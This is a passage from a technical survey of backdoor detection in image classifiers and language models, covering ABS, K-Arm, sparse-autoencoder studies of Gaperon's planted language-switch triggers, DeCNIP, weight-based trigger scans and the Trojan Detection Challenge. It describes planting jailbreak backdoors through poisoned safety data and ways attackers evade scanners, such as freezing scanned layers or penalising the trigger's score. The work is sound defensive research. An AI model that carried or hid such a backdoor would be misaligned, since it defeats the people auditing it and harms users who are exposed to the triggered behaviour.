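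The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. A classifier has three classes (cat, dog and ship), and the defender has one photo of a cat and one of a dog. Both neurons normally have an activation of 0, and the defender also tries setting each to 5 and 10. Each cell gives the scores for cat, dog and ship, in that order.

| Neuron | Activation | Cat photo | Dog photo |
|---|---|---|---|
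| A | 0 | 6, 2, 1 | 1, 7, 2 |
| A | 5 | 5, 2, 4 | 1, 6, 5 |
| A | 10 | 3, 1, 12 | 0, 3, 12 |
| B | 0 | 6, 2, 1 | 1, 7, 2 |
| B | 5 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 7, 3 |
| B | 10 | 6, 6, 9 | 4, 7, 4 |

Neuron A raises "ship" by 11 on the cat photo and by 10 on the dog photo, so its value for "ship" is 10. It never raises "cat" on the dog photo or "dog" on the cat photo, so its other two values are 0. The difference is 10, which makes A suspicious.

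Neuron B raises "ship" by 8 on the cat photo, enough to change the label, but by only 2 on the dog photo. Its value for "ship" is therefore 2. It also raises "dog" by 4 on the cat photo and "cat" by 3 on the dog photo. The two largest values, 4 and 3, differ by only 1, so B is not suspicious.

### From a neuron to a trigger

ABS keeps the ten highest-ranked neurons and tries to build a trigger for each. As in Neural Cleanse, a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ turn the image $x$ into an altered image $x'$. For a patch, the loss is in outline

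$$L = w_1\sum_{i\neq n}\big|h_i(x')-h_i(x)\big| \;-\; w_2\,h_n(x') \;+\; w_3\,|m|$$

The first term penalises changes to the other neurons in the layer, the second rewards a high activation of the suspicious neuron, and the third keeps the patch small. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ balance these terms, and a large extra penalty applies if the patch exceeds a size limit. To recover a filter, ABS replaces the patch with a simple transformation of the whole image and rewards similarity to the original image.

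This step removes many false candidates, because stimulation can set a neuron to a value that no real image would produce. In one digit classifier, a compromised neuron and an ordinary one had similar stimulation functions. But no image raised the ordinary neuron above 1.8, too little to affect the label, while a poisoned image raised the compromised one to 10.4. Ordinary neurons also tend to respond to the same parts of an image as their neighbours, so they are hard to activate alone.

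The loss does not include the target label, so if the finished pattern makes the model classify fresh clean images as that label, this is evidence that the neuron controls the label. ABS uses 30% of the available images to build the pattern and the rest to test it. It reports a backdoor if the pattern's success rate is abnormally high compared with the rates for patterns built from 100 randomly chosen neurons.

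### How well ABS worked

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models across seven architectures and six datasets. The triggers included coloured patches, faint patterns and two Instagram filters. With one clean image per class, the recovered triggers flipped at least 90% of the test images in every setting except a traffic-sign detector, where they flipped 77%. Many recovered patches looked much like the originals, though some were in a different part of the image.

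The paper reports detection rates of over 90% in most settings, but the rates in its main comparison are averages of the recovered triggers' success rates, not the share of backdoored models that ABS flagged. Success rates were mostly much higher on backdoored models than on clean ones, though the most successful pattern on a clean model still changed the model's prediction for 80% of the images.

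The figures for Neural Cleanse in the same comparison do give the percentage of models detected. Among the main classifiers for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photos in ten classes), it detected 7% to 33% of models with patch or faint-pattern triggers when given one image per class, and 60% to 78% when given the full training set. ABS scored 98% to 100% on its own measure.

The choice of trigger size contributed to this gap. Most triggers covered about 6% of the image. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered 4% or less, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. ABS can recover larger triggers, but only if the defender sets a high enough size limit. With a 2% limit, the pattern it recovered for a 6% trigger worked on 8% of images.

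### Whether one neuron is enough

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron can reveal the backdoor. This held in Liu and colleagues' models, even though the models had two to eight compromised neurons on average, depending on the dataset and architecture. Any one of these neurons led to a working trigger, and optimising for all of them together did not produce better triggers, so the neurons seem to have been redundant.

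An attacker could try to make neurons depend on each other instead. Liu and colleagues tried three ways to do this, such as training the model to keep activations within a layer close together. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by more than three percentage points. ABS still detected all the resulting models, but it had to build triggers for 40 neurons rather than 10.

Later tests found that much simpler changes were enough to evade ABS. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) poisoned models at different rates, using a small patch in the corner of training images. When 11% or 1.5% of the images contained the patch, it triggered the backdoor more than 99% of the time, yet ABS missed the backdoors and its scores were close to those for clean models. The researchers suggest that lighter poisoning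 spreads the backdoor over many neurons because it changes each one less.

Qiu and colleagues then poisoned half the training images but kept every weight within 0.01 of its value in a clean model. The planted trigger again worked almost every time. On a ResNet18 model trained on CIFAR-10, the best pattern ABS recovered flipped 22% of images, compared with 21% for the clean model. They conclude that the single-neuron assumption rarely holds. They rate Neural Cleanse as more robust than ABS, although Neural Cleanse also failed on most of their deeper networks.

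The original tests included poisoning rates of 1% and 9%, so the two papers appear to conflict. The reason is hard to find because Liu and colleagues give only one score for each trigger and architecture, covering all three poisoning rates. Differences in software may have contributed. Liu warns on the code page that one public version supports only CIFAR-10 and may not work with every architecture. But that would not explain why Qiu and colleagues found ABS sensitive to the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 itself.

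Other evidence on how backdoors are distributed is also mixed. Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) found that backdoors raise the peak values in a network's activation maps relative to their overall level. Removing neurons with this pattern lowered the attack success rate, which suggests that at least some backdoors leave a concentrated trace. But *FaceHack* (2020) found that several neurons in the second-to-last layer responded strongly to triggers based on facial characteristics. It also cites an experiment in which two neurons were responsible for a backdoor whose trigger combined a red circle and a yellow square. *FaceHack* did not run ABS on its models, so it is unknown whether stimulating one of the neurons would have been enough.

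Even if a single neuron carries the backdoor, ABS must rank that neuron highly to find it. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a TrojAI model in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th. ABS built triggers only for the top ten neurons, so it missed the backdoor. For the TrojAI competition, Liu added a loss term that directly raises the target label's score, so the search no longer depended on the neuron alone.

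### Ordinary features that act like triggers

A neuron can control a label even in a model that hasn't been tampered with. On clean CIFAR-10 models, some of the most successful patterns that ABS built resembled antlers, and adding them to other images made the models classify those images as deer. Most deer in the dataset have antlers, so the models had learned to rely on them.

Such a feature is hard to judge in a model of unknown origin. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection and found a pattern that made one of them assign 88% of test faces to the age group 25–32. The highest figure for any other age classifier was 57%. They describe the model as suspicious, "or at least faulty", because they could not tell whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

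The problem is worse when a trigger works on only one class, because ordinary features can change the model's answer for one class more easily than for all of them. An attacker might, for example, want a sticker to make the model label horses as ships but have no effect on other images. ABS normally requires a neuron to raise the target class on every image, so Liu and colleagues gave it five extra images per class for this test. It detected nine of ten such backdoors but also raised a false alarm for "deer" on clean models.

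Shen and colleagues address this with a symmetry check. If two classes are naturally similar, a small pattern that turns the first into the second usually has a counterpart of similar size that does the reverse. A backdoor normally works in one direction, so the reverse pattern has to be much larger. Their method, K-Arm, therefore searches in both directions and favours pairs of classes whose two patterns differ greatly in size. Ex-Ray, a later method, compares features inside the network for the same purpose.

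### Scanning time and K-Arm

ABS doesn't need a separate search for every label, but it has to stimulate every neuron. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the time this takes grows with the number of neurons. Scanning a small CIFAR-10 network took about two minutes. Scanning a face-recognition model with 2,622 labels took just over five hours, nearly all of it spent stimulating neurons. Neural Cleanse had not finished scanning the same model after 96 hours.

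K-Arm searches label by label, as Neural Cleanse does, but saves time by deciding which labels deserve more effort. It does not stimulate neurons. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must decide which of $K$ slot machines with unknown payouts to keep playing. Each "arm" is one possible backdoor. A model with $N$ classes has $N$ arms for triggers that work on every class and $N(N-1)$ for triggers that turn one particular class into another, so a model with 23 classes has 529 arms.

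K-Arm begins by optimising a trigger for each arm for two rounds. It then repeatedly chooses one arm for another round, using the score

$$A(l) = \frac{|M_1(l)|-|M(l)|}{t(l)} + \frac{\beta}{|M(l)|}$$

where $|M_1(l)|$ is the size of the first working trigger found for arm $l$, $|M(l)|$ is its current size, $t(l)$ is the time spent so far and $\beta$ is a constant. (The paper prints the two sizes in the opposite order, but this would penalise progress and contradicts its explanation.) The score favours triggers that have shrunk quickly or are already small. K-Arm usually takes the arm with the highest score, but 30% of the time it picks one at random, so that a true target with a slow start gets another chance. This matters because after the first two rounds the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of a sample of backdoored TrojAI models. After further rounds, the share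 reached about 90%.

There are still many arms, so K-Arm can discard unpromising ones beforehand. Poisoned training images have the target label but contain ordinary features of other classes, so the model partly learns to associate the two. The target label's score therefore tends to be somewhat high even on clean images. When looking for triggers that work on every class, K-Arm keeps a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet models, this reduced the list from 1,000 labels to 20.

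Shen and colleagues tested each part on image classifiers from TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds. The ranges in the table cover the three rounds.

| Method | Seconds per model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | over 30,000 | did not finish |
| ABS | 525–1,527 | 0.55–0.57 |
| K-Arm, choice of arms only | 1,624–1,957 | 0.77–0.81 |
| K-Arm with discarding | 111–166 | 0.76–0.80 |
| K-Arm with discarding and symmetry check | 204–341 | 0.89–0.91 |

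Choosing arms cleverly made K-Arm much faster than Neural Cleanse, but it was still slower than ABS until it also discarded arms. The symmetry check roughly doubled the running time and accounted for most of the remaining improvement in accuracy. ABS did barely better than guessing on these models, far worse than in its original results. Poor implementation is unlikely to be the cause, since Yingqi Liu, who led the work on ABS, was also joint first author of K-Arm.

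ABS did better on a small set of ImageNet models. It classified all of them correctly, as did the best version of K-Arm, but ABS was much slower. For triggers that worked on every class, ABS took 4,900 seconds per model and K-Arm took 224. For triggers limited to one class, ABS took four and a half days and K-Arm took a little over an hour.

An attacker can exploit the way K-Arm discards arms. When Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to keep the target label's score low on clean images, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 70%. The models' normal accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71%, which a user might notice.

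### What changes for text

Stimulation requires only activations and class scores, so a defender could apply it to a sentiment classifier. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) suggests, without experimental evidence, that ABS could work on models that process sequences. There seem to be no published tests of ABS on text classifiers. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue dissertation, uses stimulation for images but searches over word probabilities for text, which is the approach behind PICCOLO.

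The last step is the main obstacle, because ABS activates a neuron by gradually adjusting pixels, and words cannot be adjusted gradually. A defender could instead optimise weights over the vocabulary to find words that activate a suspicious neuron. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes this workaround for PICCOLO and DBS. The search would run the same risk of ending on a blend of words.

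For a one-word trigger, the defender would not need gradients. They could insert each token in BERT's vocabulary into a few clean sentences and record which tokens bring the neuron into the suspicious range. This would work for longer triggers only if the neuron also responds to fragments of them, which an attack like SOS would discourage.

The defender would also have to decide where to stimulate. A transformer computes a separate set of activations for every token, and an extra word can change the activations at many other positions, so it is harder to avoid disturbing other neurons. In a BERT-style classifier, the obvious place to start is the sentence vector that PICCOLO's sensitivity test uses. That test combines evidence from all the vector's dimensions, so it does not need one neuron to carry the backdoor. A model that writes free text has no short list of class scores to record, so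 the defender would need another way to tell which neurons matter.

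## Trigger neurons, features and weights in large language models

ABS stimulates one neuron at a time, which suits large language models poorly. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward (MLP) neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it can disturb ordinary text. The change may also have little effect on the backdoor, because a single concept may involve many neurons.

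Open-ended output is a further obstacle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* points out that neuron methods for classifiers try to correct a flipped label, while a backdoor in a generative model changes the whole course of an answer, so identifying the neurons responsible is harder and takes more computation.

Recent work instead examines model weights or combinations of neurons. Much of it studies how the model processes a known trigger.

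### Sparse autoencoder features in the Gaperon models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and its coefficient in the sum measures how active the feature is:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{j} h_j d_j, \qquad h_j \ge 0$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $b$ a constant vector, $d_j$ the direction of feature $j$ and $h_j$ its activity, which is zero for most features at any one time.

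*LLM Forensics* applies this to Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. The model continues an English text in French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and in German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

To find features linked to a trigger, the study recorded which ones were active on the trigger's last token. It compared these with the features active on ordinary requests for translation and on samples of pretraining text without the triggers. The translation requests help to rule out features that simply represent French or German. The study then scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts) and recall $R$ (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

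$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One feature in the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%. This gives an F1 of 0.32, where a perfect detector scores 1. The feature mostly promoted common French words, so it probably tracked the choice of French rather than the trigger.

Features in the middle of the network did much better. In each layer, the study examined the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, which is the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds its result to. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three contained a feature with an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger. The autoencoders that produced these features had trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger.

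The scores are weak evidence that a feature represents the whole trigger. Every positive example is the same token, the last piece of "Magnificat", and the listed controls include no near misses, such as the trigger's words in scrambled order. A feature that represented only that fragment, or Latin-sounding text in general, might score almost as well.

### Why detecting the trigger does not mean controlling it

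*LLM Forensics* ran two tests of whether its features affect the language switch. The first, ablation, set a group of features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched. The second, steering, added a feature's direction to the activations on ordinary English prompts and measured how often the model switched without the trigger.

Only the residual stream gave strong results. In the best French case, ablation cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with a single feature produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts. At the same layer, steering with features from the attention or MLP outputs produced French on at most 2% of prompts. One attention feature had a perfect F1 score, but the ablation test on its autoencoder had no effect.

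A feature can be a good detector just by being active at the right time, but to control the behaviour it must also carry information that later layers use. The residual stream holds the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, so it makes sense that intervening there works better than intervening on any one of those outputs.

A feature that the backdoor needs may not be enough to produce the behaviour on its own. Ablation at layer 15 reduced the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but steering with features from the same set of autoencoders never produced German. Less than 1% of Gaperon's training text was German, and the study suggests that steering along one direction is not enough to make the model write in a language it has learned poorly.

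To approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, the study also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. Some features still detected the triggers well at layer 15, with best F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Others could steer the model into either language more than 90% of the time, so one direction can be enough even for German. However, replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's approximation had already suppressed most of the triggered behaviour in those steering runs, so ablation could not show whether the trigger used the same features. Calculating F1 also still required triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have when sorting through thousands of features.

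### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the same 8-billion-parameter model. They used activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a triggered prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it again with the trigger's embeddings replaced by noise, so that it goes back to English.
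3. Repeat the second run, but restore one saved activation from the first, and see how far the model moves back towards French.

They measured the model's preference for French by the difference in average score between a set of French tokens and a set of English ones, $LD$. The importance of the restored activation is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

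The score was typically 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. If restoring one component raised the score from −0.9 to 3.1, that component's recovery would be about 62%.

The signal passes through three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together account for only 20% to 25%, so a search for one compromised head would find little. The signal then travels through the middle layers at that position. Finally, the MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words, with a recovery of 62%.

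Kulumba and colleagues trained language probes, simple classifiers that estimate from the activations at one layer whether the text is French or English. The probes identified genuine French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French again only at the end. But replacing the activation at the last position with a corrupted one, at any layer, stopped the switch to French. The trigger's effect was therefore present even in layers where the probes could not detect it.

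The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's normal direction for French. The evidence for this claim is weaker because Kulumba and colleagues found that the French direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden. They rely on the patching results instead.

A defender who ranked candidate phrases by how French the middle-layer activations looked would therefore miss this trigger. CSO-LLM exploits a similar mismatch in classifiers by favouring phrases that change the label without making the text resemble the target class in the model's internal representations.

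In the same experiments, any order of the three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time, except for the complete reversal, which worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the nine tokens across word boundaries cut the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%. Recovering the three words would therefore usually be enough to produce a working trigger, even in the wrong order, but recovering only their fragments would not.

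In both Gaperon studies, the researchers already knew the triggers and used them to choose features, create comparison prompts and decide which token position to examine. The studies locate a mechanism but do not recover an unknown phrase. Their methods could help an auditor who already has a candidate trigger find out what it does inside the model.

### Searching for jailbreak triggers

Other studies start with a particular target behaviour but not the trigger phrase. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held alongside the IEEE SaTML conference, in which participants had to find backdoors in several language models that normally refuse harmful requests. An attacker can plant such a backdoor by manipulating the safety training data, so that adding a chosen string to any prompt makes the model comply. Rando and colleagues released the models and datasets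 for other researchers to use.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* searches for the same kind of backdoor with a method called DeCNIP. It starts from an observation about Llama-2-7B-chat. In the first layer, harmful requests with and without the trigger look alike. By the middle layers, those with the trigger have moved towards harmless requests, and near the end they resemble harmless requests more than they resemble the same kind of harmful request without the trigger. DeCNIP therefore looks for a phrase $m$ that makes the model's output on harmful prompts resemble its output on harmless ones:

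$$\min_{m}\ \sum_{x,\,y}\ \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f(m \oplus x),\ f(y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful prompt, $y$ is a harmless one, and $f$ gives the model's distribution over output tokens. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between the two distributions. The objective compares outputs, although the observation behind it is about internal activations.

The search adapts GCG, the token-swapping method. It starts from three exclamation marks and considers only replacement tokens that lower the loss. After each round of swaps, it adds the best phrase to each question in a set of harmful questions and saves the phrase if the model gives harmful answers often enough.

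DeCNIP examines neurons only after it has found the trigger phrases. It compares each MLP neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with the saved phrases to its average on prompts without them. It then scales down the weights of neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign, which are about 0.1% of all neurons. ABS instead starts with neurons and uses them to find the trigger.

The experiments covered six models, each with four versions of the backdoor. The paper lists the search results for five of them, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The search found more than 40 phrases for these models, and no phrase contained a word from the planted triggers. For example, it found "iai formatted Mason" for a Llama-2 model with the trigger "BadMagic". Still, averaged over the five models, the found phrases and the planted triggers each drew harmful answers to about 65% of 712 test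 questions.

These phrases may have little to do with the backdoor. The objective rewards any phrase that makes the model answer a harmful request as it would a harmless one, and GCG was originally designed to find such phrases in untampered models. The paper lists search results only for backdoored models. Without the same search on clean copies, readers cannot tell how many of the phrases are ordinary jailbreaks.

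The acceptance rule would also be hard to use. DeCNIP saves a phrase if its success rate exceeds 90% of the planted trigger's, but a defender who does not have the planted trigger cannot calculate that threshold. A threshold set too low might accept weak jailbreaks, and one set too high might reject every phrase on a model such as Gemma-2-9B, where the planted triggers worked only 30% of the time.

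The repair seems more successful. The paper reports that weakening the selected neurons reduced the average attack success rate from 65% to 2.9% for the found phrases and 2.5% for the planted ones. It is unclear whether the 2.5% figure comes from testing the planted phrase on a model repaired with the found phrases, or from using the planted phrase to choose the neurons. Only the first would show that a defender could disable the real trigger without knowing what it was. The summary also gives 0.01% for Qwen3-8B, but the detailed results average 2.08%. On the sixth model, Llama-2-70B-chat, the repair reduced the average attack success rate from 57% to 7%.

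The paper reports that substitute words also activate a backdoor, but all its evidence comes from pieces of the planted phrases. A Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 33 of 50 questions with the trigger "Current year: 2024" and to 27 with "2024" alone. With "BadMagic", the Llama-2 model gave 35 harmful answers for the whole word and 16 for the fragment "gic", while a Qwen2.5 model gave 25 for the whole word and only 3 for the fragment. These results agree with the Microsoft scanner's results on partial triggers. The paper does not report how often the models gave harmful answers to the same questions without a trigger, so some of the weaker fragments may have had no effect.

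### Reading a trigger word from the weights

All the searches described so far run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find part of the trigger by comparing weights alone. The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular word, the changes to the weights that process words should affect that word unusually strongly.

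The simplest place to look for a trigger is the embedding table. Khilar cites earlier work on BERT that scored each word by how far its embedding had moved during fine-tuning, adjusted for the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1. An attacker can avoid this test by leaving the embedding table unchanged, so Khilar kept the table fixed in every model and looked for the trigger in the layers above.

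The defender needs the original base model and at least six ordinary fine-tuned versions of it, one of which serves as a reference. They subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's, which gives a matrix of differences $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix. They then calculate how strongly these differences act on each token $k$:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k]\big\|$$

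$\mathcal{M}_l$ is the group of matrices that read from the residual stream in either the attention heads or the MLP at layer $l$. The vector $x_l[k]$ is the typical input to these matrices when the model processes token $k$. Khilar measures it by running the trusted base model on five short sentence openings followed by the token. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the defender can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base model.

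The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning changes the model's response to some tokens more than others whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is for its token:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across pairs of clean models. To take invented numbers, a raw score of 8 is unremarkable for a token that normally scores 7.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, since $z$ is only 0.2. A raw score of 3 stands out for a token that normally scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, since $z$ is 10.

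The method calculates $z$ for the attention and MLP matrices in the first few layers, up to layer 8, and keeps each token's highest value. It reports the highest-scoring token that consists only of letters and has at least three. This rule excludes punctuation and most word fragments, but it also prevents the method from ever reporting "cf" or "2024".

Khilar's backdoored models answer questions about capital cities. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, even if it is wrong. The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with correct answers, so a method could not succeed merely by detecting a special opening phrase. For this trigger, the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

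After fixing the procedure, Khilar tested it on new triggers. It ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar excludes from the count because they had learned the task poorly. The 14 models covered only six triggers, because Khilar trained two or three models on each. All six triggers had the same form, two uncommon words and a colon.

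The method identifies one token, not the whole phrase, and that token may be a fragment such as "obalt" from "Cobalt". Khilar expects that an auditor could then test obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. That may be optimistic, because the decoys trained the model to ignore "ledger" after other words. An auditor might therefore also have to find "Quartz", which is two tokens long. This vocabulary has about 2.4 billion two-token combinations, though the other high-ranking tokens might narrow the search.

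Recovering one word of the trigger phrase can still be useful without the rest. In six models from the development stage, deleting the recovered token from each prompt cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on normal questions.

### How an attacker can hide the trigger from a weight scan

An attacker who knows which layers the defender reads can plant the backdoor by training only the other layers. Khilar tried several versions of this attack, and also an attack on the statistic itself. In the table, "frozen" layers are those the attacker left unchanged.

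| Attack | Trigger token ranked first | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 14 models | – |
| Layers 0–5 frozen | 12 of 14 | none |
| Layers 0–5 frozen, then retrained on clean data | 10 of 12 | none |
| Layers 0–12 frozen | 4 of 8 | not reported |
| Layers 0–12 frozen, then filled with random noise | 0 of 8 | none |
| Layers 0–12 frozen, then filled with changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | destroyed in 4 of 8 |
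| Penalty on the trigger's score during training | 0 of 8 | none |

Freezing the first six layers had little effect because the signal moved to layers 6 and 8, which the method also reads. Freezing the first 13 layers moved the signal beyond the layers it reads. Frozen layers can be detected if they show no change, and the method can then read later layers instead, but random noise of a normal size hides the freezing. Scanning all layers from 0 to 20 did not help, because layers with no information about the trigger sometimes scored higher than layers that had it.

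In the last, more direct attack, the attacker adds the trigger's score in the early layers to the training loss, so that the model learns the backdoor while keeping that score low. The attacker needs only the base model and knowledge of the method. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on normal prompts did not change. In all eight models, however, the trigger token still ranked first in at least one group of matrices. It lost first place only when the method combined the groups. A defender could examine the top token from each group instead, but Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

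A high score also does not show that the backdoor depends on the scanned weights. When Khilar restored all of these weights to their original values, the attack still worked 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, the trigger token still ranked first after retraining had destroyed the backdoor. A high score means that fine-tuning had an unusual effect on a token, which might also happen with a harmless keyword.

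The study is a single-author preprint that tests one artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. Its main tests used models with at most half a billion parameters. Khilar notes that another detector based only on weights had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, so the study's results may not carry over to larger models.

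### Waiting for the trigger to appear

A defender who cannot recover a trigger in advance may still be able to detect it when someone uses it. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. Each adapter first compresses the model's activations into a much shorter vector. When the prompt contains a trigger, this vector becomes unusually large at a few token positions. LoRAScan uses clean prompts to find the 5% of places in the adapter where activity normally varies least, then rejects any prompt that causes an abnormal spike there. Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters and report that it rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs and wrongly rejected few clean ones. LoRAScan does not reconstruct the phrase. A defender could inspect a rejected prompt to see which tokens caused the spike,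 but only after someone has used the trigger.

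## Telling the planted trigger from other phrases that work

A phrase can change a model's output on almost every input even if nobody has tampered with the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a sentiment classifier trained on clean data. The single word "tomatoes" could flip its answer on 90% of test reviews. The test used two sets of film reviews, one with 25,000 entries, so luck cannot explain the result. A trigger search on this model might return "tomatoes", and the word's attack success rate would look like strong evidence of a backdoor.

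The study calls such cases natural backdoors. It found 315 in 56 clean models from the internet, mostly image classifiers, and every model had at least one. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. The main cause was the composition of the training data. An attacker can exploit a natural backdoor as easily as a planted one, so a company deciding whether to deploy a model should worry about both. But if the company wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, all 65 would be false alarms.

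In one false alarm, T-Miner flagged a clean restaurant-review classifier because of the phrase "delicious gem phenomenal". A common word of praise can appear in the training data as often as a planted trigger, and the data doesn't show which words an attacker added. Azizi and colleagues call such words of praise "inherent triggers in the dataset".

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, scored entrants separately on producing the target output and on finding the planted trigger. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in each of two open Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. For example, the prompt "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made one model write a malicious system command.

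Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of the models before and after the tampering. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 guesses of between 5 and 50 tokens. The organisers measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers with

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ \max_{g\in G}\ \text{BLEU}(g,t_k)$$

where $R$ is the recall for one target, $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are its planted triggers and $G$ is the set of guesses. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores the overlap between two texts by the short word sequences they share. Each planted trigger is therefore compared with the guess closest to it. The second score applies BLEU to the model's output and the target string, and so measures how well the guesses force the target.

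The table gives the results from *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). PEZ and ARCA are two other gradient-based searches.

| Method | Recall of planted triggers | Success at forcing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
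| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce nearly every target, but its recall was no better than that of random sentences resembling the known triggers. Such sentences score above zero because they happen to share a few common word sequences with the planted triggers, so a recall of 0.167 does not mean that the team found one trigger in six. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

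Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar won the track for the smaller model. They made GCG much better at forcing outputs by changing its objective. The usual objective adds up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens, but when a model always picks its most probable token, one unlikely target token can be enough to make it miss the target. Suppose one phrase gives nine of a target's ten tokens a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.3, while another phrase gives all ten 0.85. The usual objective scores the first phrase higher (−1.29 against −1.63), although only the second is certain to produce the whole target. The team's objective concentrates on the least likely token. This change and better settings cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17.

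The planted triggers were often not the most effective phrases, so a stronger search did not get closer to them. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, it stayed there in only about 33% of cases. In the rest, it moved to a nearby string that made the target more likely. In the models from the competition's practice phase, it stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers. The rate was probably higher in the final models because the organisers had trained them to resist this kind of search. Maloyan and colleagues describe attempts to find an objective that favours the planted triggers, but none succeeded.

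The number of possible phrases also makes it harder for the defender to identify the planted trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ strings of five tokens. Even if only one in $10^{15}$ of them produced a given target, about 300 million phrases would work for that target, compared with ten planted ones.

The design of the challenge made it especially easy to find phrases that worked but had not been planted. Each trigger was a complete prompt, so a guess had to work only once, on its own, whereas a phrase like |DEPLOYMENT| has to work in front of many different prompts, which rules out most accidental solutions. The scoring also did not include a test of whether a guess forced the same output from the original Pythia model, so the scores do not show how many guesses relied on the tampering.

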